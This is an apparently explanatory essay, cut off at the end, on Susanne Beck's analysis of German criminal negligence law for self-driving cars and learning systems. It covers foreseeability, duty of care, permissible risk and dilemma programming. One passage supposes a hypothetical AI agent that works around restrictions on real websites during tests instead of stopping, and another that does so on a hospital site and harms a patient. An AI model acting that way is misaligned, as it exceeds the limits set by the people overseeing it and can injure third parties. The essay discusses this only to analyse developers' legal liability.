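# Susanne Beck on Criminal Negligence, Permissible Risk and Learning Systems

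## German negligence law and the problem Beck poses

Susanne Beck is a German legal scholar who has held a chair at the University of Hannover since 2013, teaching criminal law, comparative law and legal philosophy. She has worked on robotics and law for more than a decade and belongs to a working group of the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, according to a biography published by the Silbersalz science and media festival. She asks whether the German law of negligence, which judges and scholars developed for careless humans, still works when a learning machine causes the harm.

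Beck makes most of her argument in two texts. The first, "Das Dilemma-Problem und die Fahrlässigkeitsdogmatik" (The Dilemma Problem and the Doctrine of Negligence), is a chapter in *Autonome Systeme und neue Mobilität* (2017), a volume of conference papers edited by the Würzburg criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf. The dilemma arises when a self-driving car can no longer avoid a collision and can only steer towards one victim or another. Before discussing it, Beck examines how autonomous cars affect each condition of negligence. In the second text, *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020) (The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility through Digitalization and Learning Systems), she widened the subject from cars to learning systems in general. She had published an English article, "Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law", in 2016, before both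 texts, and returned to the theme in *Diffusion individueller rechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit beim Einsatz lernender Systeme* (2023).

### When carelessness is a crime

Lawyers use the word negligence (Fahrlässigkeit) in civil and in criminal law, but not in quite the same sense. A civil court wants to know who should pay for a loss, and anyone who fell below the standard of safety that others could expect has to pay. A criminal court must also ask whether it can blame this particular person. Hefendehl (2023), in *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte*, a set of lecture notes for law students in Freiburg, illustrates the difference with a learner driver. In his first lesson he hits a pedestrian because, still unsure of the pedals, he treads on the clutch before the brake. He drove worse than the traffic rules demand, so in civil law he was negligent. He is nevertheless not punishable, since with his skills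 he could not have stopped in time. (The driving instructor may be another matter.)

Section 15 of the *Criminal Code* (1998) makes only intentional conduct punishable, unless a provision expressly extends punishment to negligence. For injuries caused by machines, the most important of these provisions are § 222, on negligent killing, and § 229, on negligent bodily injury. None covers ordinary damage to property. Brian Valerius, a criminal lawyer at Bayreuth who also wrote for Hilgendorf's volume, points out that criminal law therefore normally does not apply when an accident with an autonomous car damages only property, and the owners and insurers settle the matter under civil law.

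A person can be negligent even if they were aware of the danger. On the prevailing view that Hefendehl reports, someone who sees that harm is possible but seriously trusts that it will not happen is consciously negligent. Someone who overlooks the danger is unconsciously negligent, and both can commit the same offence. People who build or sell dangerous machines therefore do not act with intent merely because they know that an injury is possible.

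### The conditions of negligence

In her 2017 chapter, Beck lists the elements a prosecutor must establish, all of which are required for the charge to succeed. The accused must have breached a duty of care and thereby caused the death or injury. The harm must be attributable to the accused, and it must have been foreseeable and avoidable. The conduct must lie outside the permissible risk, and the accused must not have been entitled to rely on someone else to take care.

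A person breaches the duty of care (Sorgfaltspflicht) by acting less carefully than a prudent and conscientious person in the same role would have, judged by what that prudent person could have known before the harm occurred. A cyclist who rides at night without a light breaches it, because traffic regulations require one. Below-average ability is no excuse at this stage, but above-average knowledge raises the standard. Hefendehl's notes borrow the case of a biology student working as a waiter, who could have recognised the mushrooms on a guest's plate as poisonous. The student breaches the duty by serving them, even though another waiter might not.

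Conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the cyclist had stayed at home, the pedestrian would not have been hurt. But the pedestrian would also have been unhurt if the shop had not sold the bicycle or the cyclist's parents had not had children, so far too many people meet this test.

Under objective attribution (objektive Zurechnung), a harm counts as a person's doing only if that person created a danger of which the law disapproves and that danger then turned into the harm. Riding a bicycle drunk creates such a danger, unlike ordinary cycling. But if a pedestrian steps out so suddenly that a sober cyclist would have hit him too, the injury is not attributable to the drinking. The harm must also be of the kind that the broken rule exists to prevent.

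A harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the actor's position would have known from general experience of life that it could happen. Anyone who drives past children playing beside the road, for example, has to anticipate that one of them might run out. Because criminal law requires personal blame, the accused must also have been able to foresee the harm with the knowledge and abilities he actually had. He need not have foreseen every step that led to it. Once a machine learns, a central difficulty is how specific the foresight must be, whether it is enough to foresee that the machine will hurt someone one day or necessary to foresee the particular injury in the particular situation.

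Avoidability means that the accused could have prevented the harm by taking proper care. The driver reading a message when the child runs out could have put the phone away and braked. Hefendehl's learner goes free because he could not have braked any sooner.

Permissible risk (erlaubtes Risiko) is a danger that society accepts for the sake of an activity's benefits. Driving always creates some danger, but a motorist who keeps to the rules is not negligent if he hits a child who leaps out from between parked cars, where nobody could have seen it. Valerius, in Hilgendorf's volume, uses such a case in discussing autonomous cars to point out that some accidents are simply misfortunes, even though people like to name a culprit. Beck treats the question of how much danger society accepts from self-driving machines as largely unsettled.

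The reliance principle (Vertrauensgrundsatz) allows a person to assume that others will behave properly. A driver with the right of way need not slow down at every side street in case somebody ignores the sign. The courts developed the principle chiefly for road traffic. Nobody may rely on small children to behave like careful adults, or on a crowd of football supporters outside the stadium to wait for the green light. Drivers who broke the rules themselves usually cannot invoke the principle either. According to Hefendehl, however, a driver who crosses a junction at 80 km/h where the limit is 70 may still rely on the right of way, provided that his speed did not contribute to the accident and the other driver could have seen him in time.

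Scholars dispute how these conditions fit together. The majority examine the accused's personal abilities under culpability (Schuld), or personal blameworthiness, while a minority examine them earlier, as part of the definition of the offence. Hefendehl notes that the two schools almost always reach the same verdict. Another minority would drop the objective standard and ask only what the accused could have avoided. Scholars also disagree about where permissible risk belongs. Valerius treats it as the reverse side of the duty of care, so that anyone who takes all the required care is within the permissible risk by definition, whereas Beck lists it as a separate condition. She leaves the structural debate aside in both texts. That is reasonable for her purposes, since a machine nobody can predict causes problems under either arrangement, but it means the same doubt can arise under several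 headings.

### How the law reaches manufacturers

A careless driver is close to the injury. A manufacturer is a long way off, with dealers and buyers in between, and the person who designed the product may never have met anyone who used it. The best-known German decision on such cases is the Bundesgerichtshof's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), the leather-spray judgment, which lawyers cite as BGHSt 37, 106. (The Bundesgerichtshof, or Federal Court of Justice, is Germany's highest court in criminal and civil cases.)

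From late autumn 1980, a group of companies that made and sold leather sprays received reports that customers had fallen ill after using them. The customers had coughs, fever and trouble breathing, and some needed intensive care. Doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. The group examined returned cans and found no manufacturing fault. It reversed a recent increase in the silicone oil, then removed the oil entirely, then returned to the former supplier of another ingredient, but the reports continued. On 12 May 1981 the managing directors held a special meeting, where the chief chemist told them that the tests so far had given no sign of toxicity. The directors decided to commission outside tests and improve the warnings on the cans, but not to recall the sprays unless the tests showed a genuine defect. More customers fell ill. The recall began only in September 1983, after federal health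 authorities had intervened.

The regional court in Mainz convicted four managing directors of the parent company and its two sales subsidiaries. The offence was negligent bodily injury for the four injuries before the meeting and dangerous bodily injury, an intentional crime, for 38 later ones. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these convictions with minor corrections and acquitted the chemist. Only a small part of the case is therefore about negligence in the strict sense, but the court's reasoning on causation and the duty to act covers both groups of injuries.

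Nobody ever identified the substance that had made the customers ill, and the directors argued that causation was therefore unproven. The court disagreed. It held that the trial judges did not need to know why the spray was harmful, because they had excluded every other explanation with the help of experts and had thus traced the illnesses to the spray's composition. The illnesses had followed a strikingly similar course, and animal tests with the same recipes had produced comparable lung damage.

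The court then considered the cans that had already left the factory. Under section 13 of the *Criminal Code*, failing to prevent a harm can be punishable like causing it, but only for someone with a legal responsibility to prevent it. The court held that those who put a dangerous product on the market have such a responsibility, and that it can oblige them to recall the product. They have it even if they were not careless when they sold the product, because it depends on whether the danger they created is legally disapproved. The expense of a recall and the damage to the firm's reputation did not excuse the directors, given that customers' lives were in danger. Each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a joint decision to recall, so none could avoid liability by blaming the others. Permissible risk did not help them either, because there were too many injuries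 for these cans to count as the occasional defective items that mass production cannot entirely rule out.

Valerius applies the case to carmakers, starting from the court's remark that there is something to be said for basing criminal liability on the duties of civil product liability. Those duties require a manufacturer to design and build the product properly, instruct its users, watch how it performs after the sale, and recall it if necessary. For an autonomous car, his examples of flaws are avoidable programming errors and weak protection against hackers. Such a flaw is a breach of care only if the software was already behind the state of science and technology when the maker installed it, though later knowledge can still oblige the maker to recall the car. Valerius gives the remark rather more weight than the Bundesgerichtshof did. The court warned against adopting civil-law principles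 unexamined, expressly left the question open, and based the duty to recall on the directors' own earlier creation of a danger. The practical difference for carmakers may be small, because on either basis a manufacturer who learns that a model is injuring people cannot simply wait for a complete explanation.

### The taxi and the white lorry

In the second example of her 2020 article, Beck imagines a manufacturer of self-driving vehicles, with a programmer among those responsible for them. The licensing authority examines one of the vehicles, which then goes to its registered keeper, and a taxi driver takes it on the road. During one journey the driver trusts the vehicle and watches a film instead of the traffic. A white lorry is standing across the road with the sun shining on its tarpaulin, and the vehicle's sensors do not detect it. The programmer had never thought of this possibility.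 The taxi hits the lorry, bounces off and severely injures a pedestrian on the pavement.

The damage to the lorry is not a crime, for the reason given above. The pedestrian's injury, however, may be negligent bodily injury under § 229. The pedestrian might not have been hurt if the programmer had foreseen the white tarpaulin, the manufacturer had tested for it, the keeper had bought a different car, or the driver had looked up from his film. It is much harder to say whether any of them is guilty of an offence.

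Beck thinks learning systems pose a new problem because the machine itself has room to make decisions, gathering information through sensors and networks and evaluating it by itself. Many people also contribute to making any complex product, but she regards that difficulty as much the same for learning systems as for other devices. The leather-spray directors had also tried to share out their responsibility. Some learning machines change their behaviour after mistakes, and with deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks, people can no longer follow even the learning process. In such cases, which she says include the taxi, she claims that nobody can foresee which decision the machine will take in which situation or establish afterwards what the decision was based on.

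The taxi is a slightly awkward example of the second half of this claim, because Beck's account explains much of what happened. The sun was on the tarpaulin and the sensors did not react. An investigator could then ask whether a careful programmer would have tested the sensors against a bright white surface. Her claim better fits a case where the sensors detect the obstacle and the machine still does something no one can explain.

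The leather-spray judgment does not solve this problem, although the court convicted without knowing why the product was harmful. The missing explanation there concerned the link between product and illness, which the judges could establish by excluding other causes. In the taxi example, nobody doubts that the taxi injured the pedestrian. When a learning system's decision stays opaque, the missing link is between the injury and something the programmer, the manufacturer or the user should have done differently. Beck argues that a court will often be unable to prove such a mistake. She does not rule out cases in which someone demonstrably made one, but she expects them to remain the exception.

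## Foreseeability and duties of care

Before a court can look for a mistake behind an accident, it has to decide what the people involved could have foreseen. Beck argues that learning systems make this hard however the court frames the question.

### Abstract and concrete foreseeability

In her 2017 chapter in Hilgendorf's volume, Beck begins with the plain rule that people must avoid foreseeable injuries to others. Everyone who builds, sells or uses a self-driving car can foresee in the abstract that such cars will at some point injure or kill someone, although nobody has enough experience to put a figure on the risk. The concrete harm is another matter. Neither the programmer nor the user can tell which situation will arise, whom it will endanger, or what the car will do on the basis of its information and training. Beck adds that experience has not yet taught anyone to predict these cars,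 which she describes as unfamiliar actors without instincts or interests of their own. (By 2020 Beck calls them unfamiliar tools instead, and mentions complex neural networks as a further cause.)

If a court requires the accused to have foreseen the concrete injury, negligence law in effect stops applying to these machines, because their decisions will regularly be unforeseeable. If the court requires only that the accused foresaw that someone would be hurt one day, manufacturers and users would probably have to give up the machines, because someone certainly will be hurt. Society would then lose the benefits, above all the safer roads that Beck expects.

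Foreseeing an injury is not enough to make a manufacturer guilty of negligence, which also requires a breach of the duty of care. Gleß and Weigend (2014) argue in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law) that a person who can tell that an act may injure someone normally breaches this duty by doing it anyway. If this rule had no exceptions, nobody could sell even ordinary cars, because their makers know that some drivers will run people over. The law therefore permits some risks, but society has not yet settled which risks it permits for learning systems.

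The opposite threat, that nobody could ever be guilty, assumes a stricter test than German courts apply. According to Yuan, in *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt* (Learning Robots and the Offence of Negligence, 2018), the courts require only that the accused could have recognised the kind, extent and scale of the possible consequences of his carelessness. A prediction can be more specific than "someone will be hurt one day" but less specific than "this pedestrian will be hurt on this pavement". A programmer might foresee, for example, that a car could overlook a bright obstacle and drive into it.

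### Beck's two answers

In 2017 Beck finds it plausible not to treat foreseeability as a relevant hurdle to liability for self-driving cars, and to consider the probability, size and concreteness of the harm under the other conditions of negligence instead. Knowing that dangerous situations will occur generally calls for more caution, but somewhat less may be enough if a threat to the lives of bystanders is very unlikely.

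By 2020 Beck is more guarded. She writes that lawyers will have to define the requirement more closely, but leaves open how concrete the foresight must be. She warns that a purely abstract test could paralyse people who want to make or use such systems, because they would run a very high risk of punishment. She says courts should keep this risk in mind and consider probability, size and concreteness in the individual case, but does not say under which condition they should do so.

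Under the 2017 answer, a programmer cannot defend himself by pointing out that the machine is unpredictable. He has to argue that he took enough care or stayed within the permissible risk. Under the 2020 answer, he may still have the defence of unpredictability. The earlier answer is clearer, but it makes liability depend on the duty of care and the permissible risk, both of which Beck describes as unsettled for autonomous cars. Yuan also reports the view that courts use foreseeability to spare some defendants, and the 2017 answer might take that option away.

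### The tiger and the black box

The criminal law scholars Sabine Gleß (Basel) and Thomas Weigend (Cologne) ask whether someone who knows that a machine is unpredictable can therefore foresee whatever it does. They imagine a self-driving car that cannot read a slightly dirty give-way sign and injures a cyclist. The operator (their word for everyone from the manufacturer to the responsible user) will say he could not have foreseen the accident because the car processes its data autonomously. One could conclude either that operators are never negligent or that they must anticipate anything the machine might do.

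Gleß and Weigend choose the second conclusion, citing a then forthcoming article by Beck as an example of this view. They argue that a zoo director who lets a tiger out cannot defend himself by telling a passer-by it has bitten that wild animals are unpredictable. The same applies to someone who releases a machine he cannot reliably control. On this view, foreseeability does not prevent the operator from being convicted, whatever the machine does.

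The comparison is flawed because the zoo director was careless as soon as he opened the cage, and a tiger can be expected to bite people. A manufacturer who sells a thoroughly tested car has done nothing comparable, and the car may fail in a way that nobody had imagined. Gleß and Weigend themselves give the example of an engineer who discovers only after a series of accidents that his car misses right-of-way signs in certain light or weather. It is odd to hold that he could foresee the first accident merely because he knew that the car could learn.

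They soften the result by adjusting the duty of care. The more useful a machine is, the more residual risk its makers may accept, if they design and test it carefully, warn users, watch how it performs and react at once to reports of harm. After adequate tests, a manufacturer might sell a self-driving car even though it has stopped suddenly in rare, unplanned situations. Toys and combat drones would have to meet a stricter standard, because the authors see less social value in them.

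Yuan, who worked at Heidelberg University when the article appeared, reaches a similar view of foreseeability through a different argument. In machine learning, people define the problem, choose the data, select the method and evaluate the result. Courts can examine these decisions even if nobody can explain why a neural network set its internal parameters as it did. Robots that work among people can obviously injure them, and courts have treated harm as foreseeable even where the victim's blood clotted unusually badly. Establishing foreseeability may therefore not require an explanation of the network's internal workings.

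Yuan applies the foreseeability requirement to the result of a careless act, so a court needs to identify that act first. This approach is weakest in the cases that worry Beck, where nobody can say which step in building the system was careless. Without an identified careless step, there is nothing whose consequences the accused should have foreseen. The comparison with blood clotting does not help much, because in the clotting cases only the victim was unusual, whereas with an opaque network the way the harm comes about may itself be new.

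Still, Yuan's order of questions seems the best available. A manufacturer who has taken all the required care has committed no breach, even if he could foresee statistically that some injuries would occur, so the paralysis Beck fears need not follow. If he has been careless, he cannot escape liability by blaming the machine when the injury is of a kind that such carelessness tends to produce. The drawback is that liability then depends almost entirely on the standard of care.

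### What a careful programmer does

Beck doubts that the usual standard, the prudent and conscientious person in the same role, helps much in complex technical matters. Engineers are still developing these systems, most possible risks are unknown, and there is little settled practice for the prudent person to follow. Yuan says more bluntly that judges often substitute their own good sense for the standard. Narrowing the role to a careful data scientist or machine learning engineer helps only if the profession has agreed on what such people do.

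Courts therefore look to written rules, including technical norms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its German counterpart, DIN. Beck treats these norms, which are not laws, as indications of the required care. She found few that fitted, and her examples from 2020 are norms for industrial robots and personal care robots. Valerius, in Hilgendorf's volume, explains that following even a fitting norm suggests that a person took care but does not prove it. The norm records the state of science and technology, sometimes after a delay, and may be out of date by the time somebody relies on it.

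Beck also objects that some standards come from opaque procedures and reflect questionable interests, and that a company's internal guidelines mainly reflect the company's own interests. In her view, conduct deserves punishment only if it is dangerous and breaks a rule that society generally accepts, so rules that protect one group's interests have no place in criminal law. She concedes in a footnote that lobbyists also influence the legislature, but it remains under democratic control.

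Taken strictly, this left a programmer in 2020 with very little guidance. Yuan found neither statutory nor industry-wide standards for machine learning, and named the guides published by Google and Amazon as a first indication of careful practice. Beck distrusts company rules of this kind. Her objection is strongest where a firm uses its own lenient rule as an excuse, and weaker where the rule is evidence of what the firm knew. If an internal guide warns that cameras fail in glare, a prosecutor can use it to prove that the programmer knew of the danger. Such special knowledge raises the standard of care, and the court can take it into account without adopting the company's values.

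Some mistakes are also obvious without any written rule. Yuan describes a network meant to tell cars from lorries. If every car in the training pictures stands under a clear sky and every lorry under clouds, the network learns to recognise the weather instead. Other such mistakes are forgetting that a self-driving car must stop at stop signs when programming it, labelling the training data wrongly, and taking on a task without the necessary expertise. If no available method gives sufficiently precise results, the developer must do without machine learning, at least with the data he has.

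It is harder to say what counts as sufficiently precise, and Yuan's account of the usual measures shows why it matters who decides. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Suppose that only one of 100 pictures shows an obstacle. A useless program that always answers "no obstacle" is right about the other 99, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. Its recall, the share of actual obstacles that it finds, is 0. A company with a target of 99 per cent accuracy could therefore meet it with a car that never detected an obstacle. Beck's suspicion of company standards is justified in such a case, but a competent outsider could spot the error without waiting for society to agree on a norm.

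### The rules that came later

The German legislature filled some of the gaps by amending the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) in 2017 and 2021. In *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a doctoral thesis on civil liability for self-driving vehicles, Schwartz (2025) counts the new technical requirements among the criteria for whether a car is defective. The 2017 amendment covers cars that drive themselves but still have a driver. Such a car must be able to handle the driving task and obey the traffic rules, allow the driver to override it, and prompt the driver to take over early enough. The 2021 amendment allows cars without a driver in defined operating areas. These cars must detect their own limits, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate them from outside.

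The 2021 amendment also partly resolves the question in the title of Beck's chapter. She had written that no clear standard of care existed for programming a car's choice between victims, because the existing emergency rules assume a person who is in danger or witnesses it and has little time to decide. Section 1e of the Act now requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics, but the section does not specify whom the car should hit.

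These provisions mostly describe what the finished car must be able to do, and do not specify how many pictures of lorries a programmer must use or in what light to test the sensors. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer, requiring providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and to test the systems against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The metrics must suit the system's purpose, but the provider chooses them, so Beck's concern about company standards partly remains.

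The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most other provisions, and 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 at the latest for systems in those products. The timetable makes little difference for the taxi, because under Article 2 of the Act these duties don't apply directly to motor vehicles. The Commission only has to take them into account when it writes detailed rules under EU vehicle-approval law. A medical diagnosis system, which Beck also mentions, can come under the Act directly.

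Breaking one of these rules indicates negligence but, as Yuan points out, is not automatically a breach of the duty of care. Valerius makes the corresponding point about compliance. A court still has to judge the situation as it looked beforehand. The AI Act also imposes its duties mainly on companies, so a prosecutor who has proved a violation must still show which person was careless.

### The programmer of the taxi

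The programmer in Beck's example had never thought that sunlight on a white tarpaulin might hide a lorry from the sensors. He could foresee the pedestrian's injury under the abstract test, because any self-driving car may hurt someone, but not under the concrete test, because he knew nothing of this lorry or this pedestrian. A court following the case law that Yuan describes would ask whether a careful programmer could have foreseen this kind of accident.

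By 2020 this kind of error was not difficult to foresee. Yuan recalls that in 2016, in the first fatal accident of a car in automated mode, the software mistook a bright and possibly reflective lorry tarpaulin for the sky, and the car hit the lorry without braking. It is debatable whether a careful programmer should have anticipated this before 2016, but afterwards someone who built self-driving cars and had never considered it would have little excuse. The rest of the accident, in which the taxi bounced off the lorry and hit someone on the pavement, is also hardly outside general experience of traffic.

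Foreseeability does not settle whether the programmer was careless. If he tested the sensors against bright surfaces in strong sun, trained the system on suitable pictures and checked how many obstacles it missed, he may have done everything a careful programmer would have done, even though the car failed. If he did none of this, there is a good case that he breached his duty. Beck's 2017 chapter supports that conclusion, since she writes there that a programmer can be liable if the machine decides on an inadequate factual basis because he programmed it badly. She also describes him as the person who knows what information the machine processes and how it reaches a decision. This is in tension with her claim that he cannot foresee its decisions, though she adds in a footnote that his control may shrink as machines become more autonomous.

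If the sensors had registered the lorry and the car had inexplicably accelerated, there might be no earlier accident to learn from and no test that a careful programmer would obviously have run. A court would then find it hard to name any act whose consequences the programmer should have foreseen.

### When developers publish their failures

Neither Beck nor the other three authors discuss how a developer's published reports of its own systems' misconduct affect foreseeability, so applying their tests to such a report goes beyond their arguments. A hypothetical company develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the internet by themselves. It reports that during tests its model worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. Nobody was hurt, but the company has since cut off live internet access during its tests.

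These incidents would not be offences under the provisions discussed here unless someone was injured or killed. If another company's model later worked around a restriction on a hospital's website and a patient was harmed, that company could still say that nobody had foreseen that particular action. But it would have much more difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen that kind of action, at least if the two models were of a similar type and had similar access to the internet. The report would show very little about what the maker of a self-driving taxi could have foreseen.

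The report would also bear on the standard of care, because it would show that at least one developer considered it feasible to cut off live access during tests. A court could treat that as an indication of what a careful developer does, but not as proof, since other precautions might work as well. A developer that knows of a failure from its own records already has to act on that knowledge, so staying silent would not lower the standard. If firms published less because their reports could count against them, that would only make their knowledge harder to prove and give other developers a better claim that they could not have known.

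## Permissible risk and who may rely on it

Even a careful manufacturer of self-driving cars puts some people in danger. Much of Beck's argument therefore depends on how far permissible risk extends and who can invoke it.

### Why Beck would allow some danger

In her 2017 chapter, Beck rejects both a ban on self-driving cars and duties so strict that they amount to one. She recognizes that the cars will cause dangerous situations in which it is hard to say who is responsible, which is a reason one might ban them. But she expects the cars to make roads safer, and a ban would prevent that. The threat of conviction under existing negligence law could have much the same effect as a ban. In her view, makers and users still may not become careless or expose outsiders to intolerable risks.

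The idea dates back at least to 1919, when the criminal lawyer Karl Binding wrote that the more indispensable an act is, the greater the risk a person may run in performing it. In his chapter of the same volume, Hilgendorf quotes Binding and gives seat belts and airbags as modern examples. Carmakers may install them even though they occasionally injure or even kill the people they are meant to protect.

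Beck accepts that, on this argument, even a serious injury may leave nobody criminally responsible if it falls within the permissible risk. She concedes that victims and the public will sometimes find this hard to bear. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (Responsibility for Innovation in Criminal Law), explains part of the difficulty. People usually regard harm from natural causes as misfortune and harm from human action as a possible wrong, and learning machines make the two harder to tell apart. An accident with a learning car may look like a misfortune because nobody was steering, but it also follows from someone's decision to put the car on the road.

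To support the expected benefit, Beck cites a figure she says is often quoted, that human error causes about 85 per cent of road accidents. A machine does not get tired, drunk, provoked or distracted. But the figure shows only how many accidents a perfect driver might prevent. Machines also make errors, and Beck writes two pages earlier that autonomous cars may be more error-prone than other machines because they are so complex.

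Crash records are better evidence. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compares crashes involving the American company Waymo's driverless taxis up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Most of the researchers work for Waymo. Injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent rarer for the taxis, and crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists were also significantly rarer.

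The study supports Beck's premise for Waymo's cars in a few American cities. It does not yet show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, because human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 80 million miles and the study covered fewer miles than that. Other manufacturers cannot rely on Waymo's record, because the safety of one well-tested system does not justify permitting a badly tested one.

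### How much danger, and to whom

Beck names much the same factors in 2017 and 2020. One is how useful the system is and who profits from it. Another is how far the participant can control it, which matters most for the programmer and the user. A court should also consider whether people used every conceivable means to reduce the risk, and whether those in danger chose to expose themselves to it.

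The last factor explains why bystanders lower the limit. Where only people who knowingly take part are at risk, Beck would measure the permissible risk by what they have accepted. A pedestrian, unlike a passenger who boards a self-driving taxi, has not accepted the risk. Wörner, in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* (The Switchman 4.0, 2019), recalls the death of one such bystander in 2018, when a self-driving Uber failed to recognise a 49-year-old woman pushing her bicycle across the road in the dark and hit her without braking.

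The distinction is sensible but incomplete. Pedestrians have not chosen the danger from human drivers either, yet the law permits driving. Their best objection is to any danger that self-driving cars add. Beck comes close to saying this when she suggests that a manufacturer might be liable if self-driving cars are riskier than traditional ones. If the cars injure fewer pedestrians, as Waymo's apparently do, bystanders benefit too, and the lower limit may be easier to meet than it first appears.

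It is also hard to say who has freely chosen a risk. Fateh-Moghadam observes that even people who are only minimally integrated into society can no longer avoid digital technology altogether. He is writing about digital life in general, but the point weakens Beck's test. A warehouse worker whose employer brings in a learning robot knows about the danger and still comes to work, but it would be harsh to treat that as free acceptance.

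The demand for every conceivable means of reducing risk would defeat the purpose of the doctrine if taken literally, because a manufacturer can always run another test or make the car drive more slowly. Beck presumably does not mean it literally, since in 2020 she also says that once society accepts the systems, it cannot demand disproportionate safeguards from makers and users. Hilgendorf's version is easier to apply. It requires the manufacturer to do everything that is technically possible and can reasonably be expected, before and after the sale.

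Beck does not say how much weight each factor has, and she thinks an exact limit is neither possible nor necessary. She wants society to discuss openly where the benefits outweigh the dangers, and would prefer that the legislature write the result into law. Otherwise a programmer would have to guess which dangers a court will later tolerate. Until such rules exist, she asks lawyers to watch how the public's acceptance of risk changes.

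That last suggestion needs care, since people may put up with a danger simply because they are used to it. Hilgendorf illustrates this with the law's different treatment of strong spirits and cannabis, which he attributes to history and culture. Fateh-Moghadam adds that digitalization alone does not compel any particular legal conclusion. The fact that many people ride in self-driving taxis is evidence of what they tolerate, but it does not prove that the risk to everyone else is justified. This is a good reason to prefer that parliament decide which risks are permissible, as it has since done in part in the Road Traffic Act.

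### Beck's verdicts on the participants

In 2017 Beck applied her criteria to six participants whose work or decisions may lead to an unavoidable crash. For most of them, much depends on whether the state has approved the cars for road use.

| Participant | Before official approval | After official approval |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Normally not liable, because others decide whether to build and use the car | Same |
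| Programmer | May be liable for bad programming or for the choice between victims | Approval rules could settle the choice; liability for bad programming remains |
| Manufacturer | May be liable, because society has not yet accepted the risk | Normally not liable unless he creates additional risks |
| Seller | May be liable for supplying a dangerous product | Normally not liable, but may have to warn of particularly high risks |
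| Keeper | May largely rely on the others, unless he tampers with the car or picks an obviously unreliable driver | Normally within the permissible risk, with the same exceptions |
| Driver | May be liable for choosing to use the car, but not for failing to take over in the emergency | Within the permissible risk unless he increases the danger |

For Beck, the programmer is in a worse position than the researcher, although both work at the beginning of a long chain of decisions, because the programmer sets the limits within which the machine decides. The researcher has no such power, and the constitution also protects freedom of research.

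Her view of the driver is less settled than the table suggests. In the main discussion, she argues that he makes the final decision to use the car and knows that it may have to choose between victims, so a crash in which it does so can be attributed to him. In her closing summary, she says he is normally not punishable for the journey itself, and she does not make this depend on approval. The main discussion fits her general argument better, because without approval it is unclear what makes the journey's risk permissible.

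The keeper benefits from the reliance principle, since he has little influence on how others build or drive the car. But Beck does not let people trust the machine as they trust each other. Everyone knows that machines sometimes fail, and a learning car may behave in ways that are rational by its own criteria but surprise the people around it. The keeper may therefore assume that the manufacturer tested the car properly, but not that the car never makes mistakes.

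In Beck's example, an authority examined the taxi before it went on the road. If the authority approved it, Beck considers the manufacturer and the keeper protected unless they added to the danger. Whether the driver is protected depends on whether the approval allowed him to stop watching the road. If it did not, he increased the risk by watching a film. The programmer cannot rely on the approval alone if he neglected to test the sensors in bright sunlight.

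### Four ways to program an unavoidable crash

Beck's main example of an unavoidable crash is a car driving through a town at a lawful speed when a pedestrian runs into the road. The car cannot stop in time and can avoid the pedestrian only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would hit three other people. In one variation, three people are in the road and one is on the pavement. In another, the car can avoid the pedestrian only by driving into a wall, which would endanger its occupants. Beck expects choices between lives to be rare, and choices between unequal harms, such as a slight injury to a passenger and a serious one to a passer-by, to be more common.

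Beck gives the programmer four options: program nothing for such cases, install a random generator, let the user choose, or decide in advance which interests the car should protect.

The first two do not free the programmer from liability, because he can foresee that such situations will arise and could make a responsible decision about them. Even if he leaves the outcome open, he has helped to put a car on the road that can get into the situation. Beck doubts that a programmer who recognises a danger and leaves it to chance is still within the permissible risk. Hilgendorf agrees that deciding not to decide creates responsibility. He imagines three children jumping in front of a car that can steer to hit only one of them. A random generator might select the course that kills all three, and he asks who could explain that to the parents.

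Letting the user choose how the car responds might protect the programmer, but only if the user could select anything the car could do in the situation and understood the consequences. Beck considers such a system very complex but theoretically possible. The keeper or driver might then be liable for the choice. Hilgendorf objects that this only moves the problem to someone else. He seems right, since a user is not obviously better placed than an engineer to decide whom a car should hit.

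Some ways of deciding in advance how the car will act are clearly forbidden. A programmer who selects victims by age, ethnicity or sex may even be guilty of an intentional offence. He may also be liable for negligence if the car sacrifices a person when it could have damaged a fence instead. The difficult cases are those in which every option injures or kills someone.

The traditional defences do not fit here. The emergency rules do not help a programmer who sits safely at a desk. The law also treats letting harm happen more leniently than causing it, but Beck thinks this distinction fails too, because driving on and swerving are both programmed.

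She therefore proposes to extend the justification of conflicting duties (rechtfertigende Pflichtenkollision), which at present applies to failures to act. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning children acts lawfully whichever child he saves, because he cannot fulfil both duties. If one duty ranks higher, he must fulfil that one. Beck argues that the programmer is in a comparable position, since he owes duties to everyone the car might hit and cannot fulfil them all. He should go unpunished if he fulfils the higher duty or, if the duties are equal, any one of them. She would also not punish him if it is doubtful which duty ranks higher.

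The defence covers only the choice between victims. If careful programming would have made the car recognise the danger earlier and brake, the programmer can still be liable for creating the situation.

### The switchman's answer

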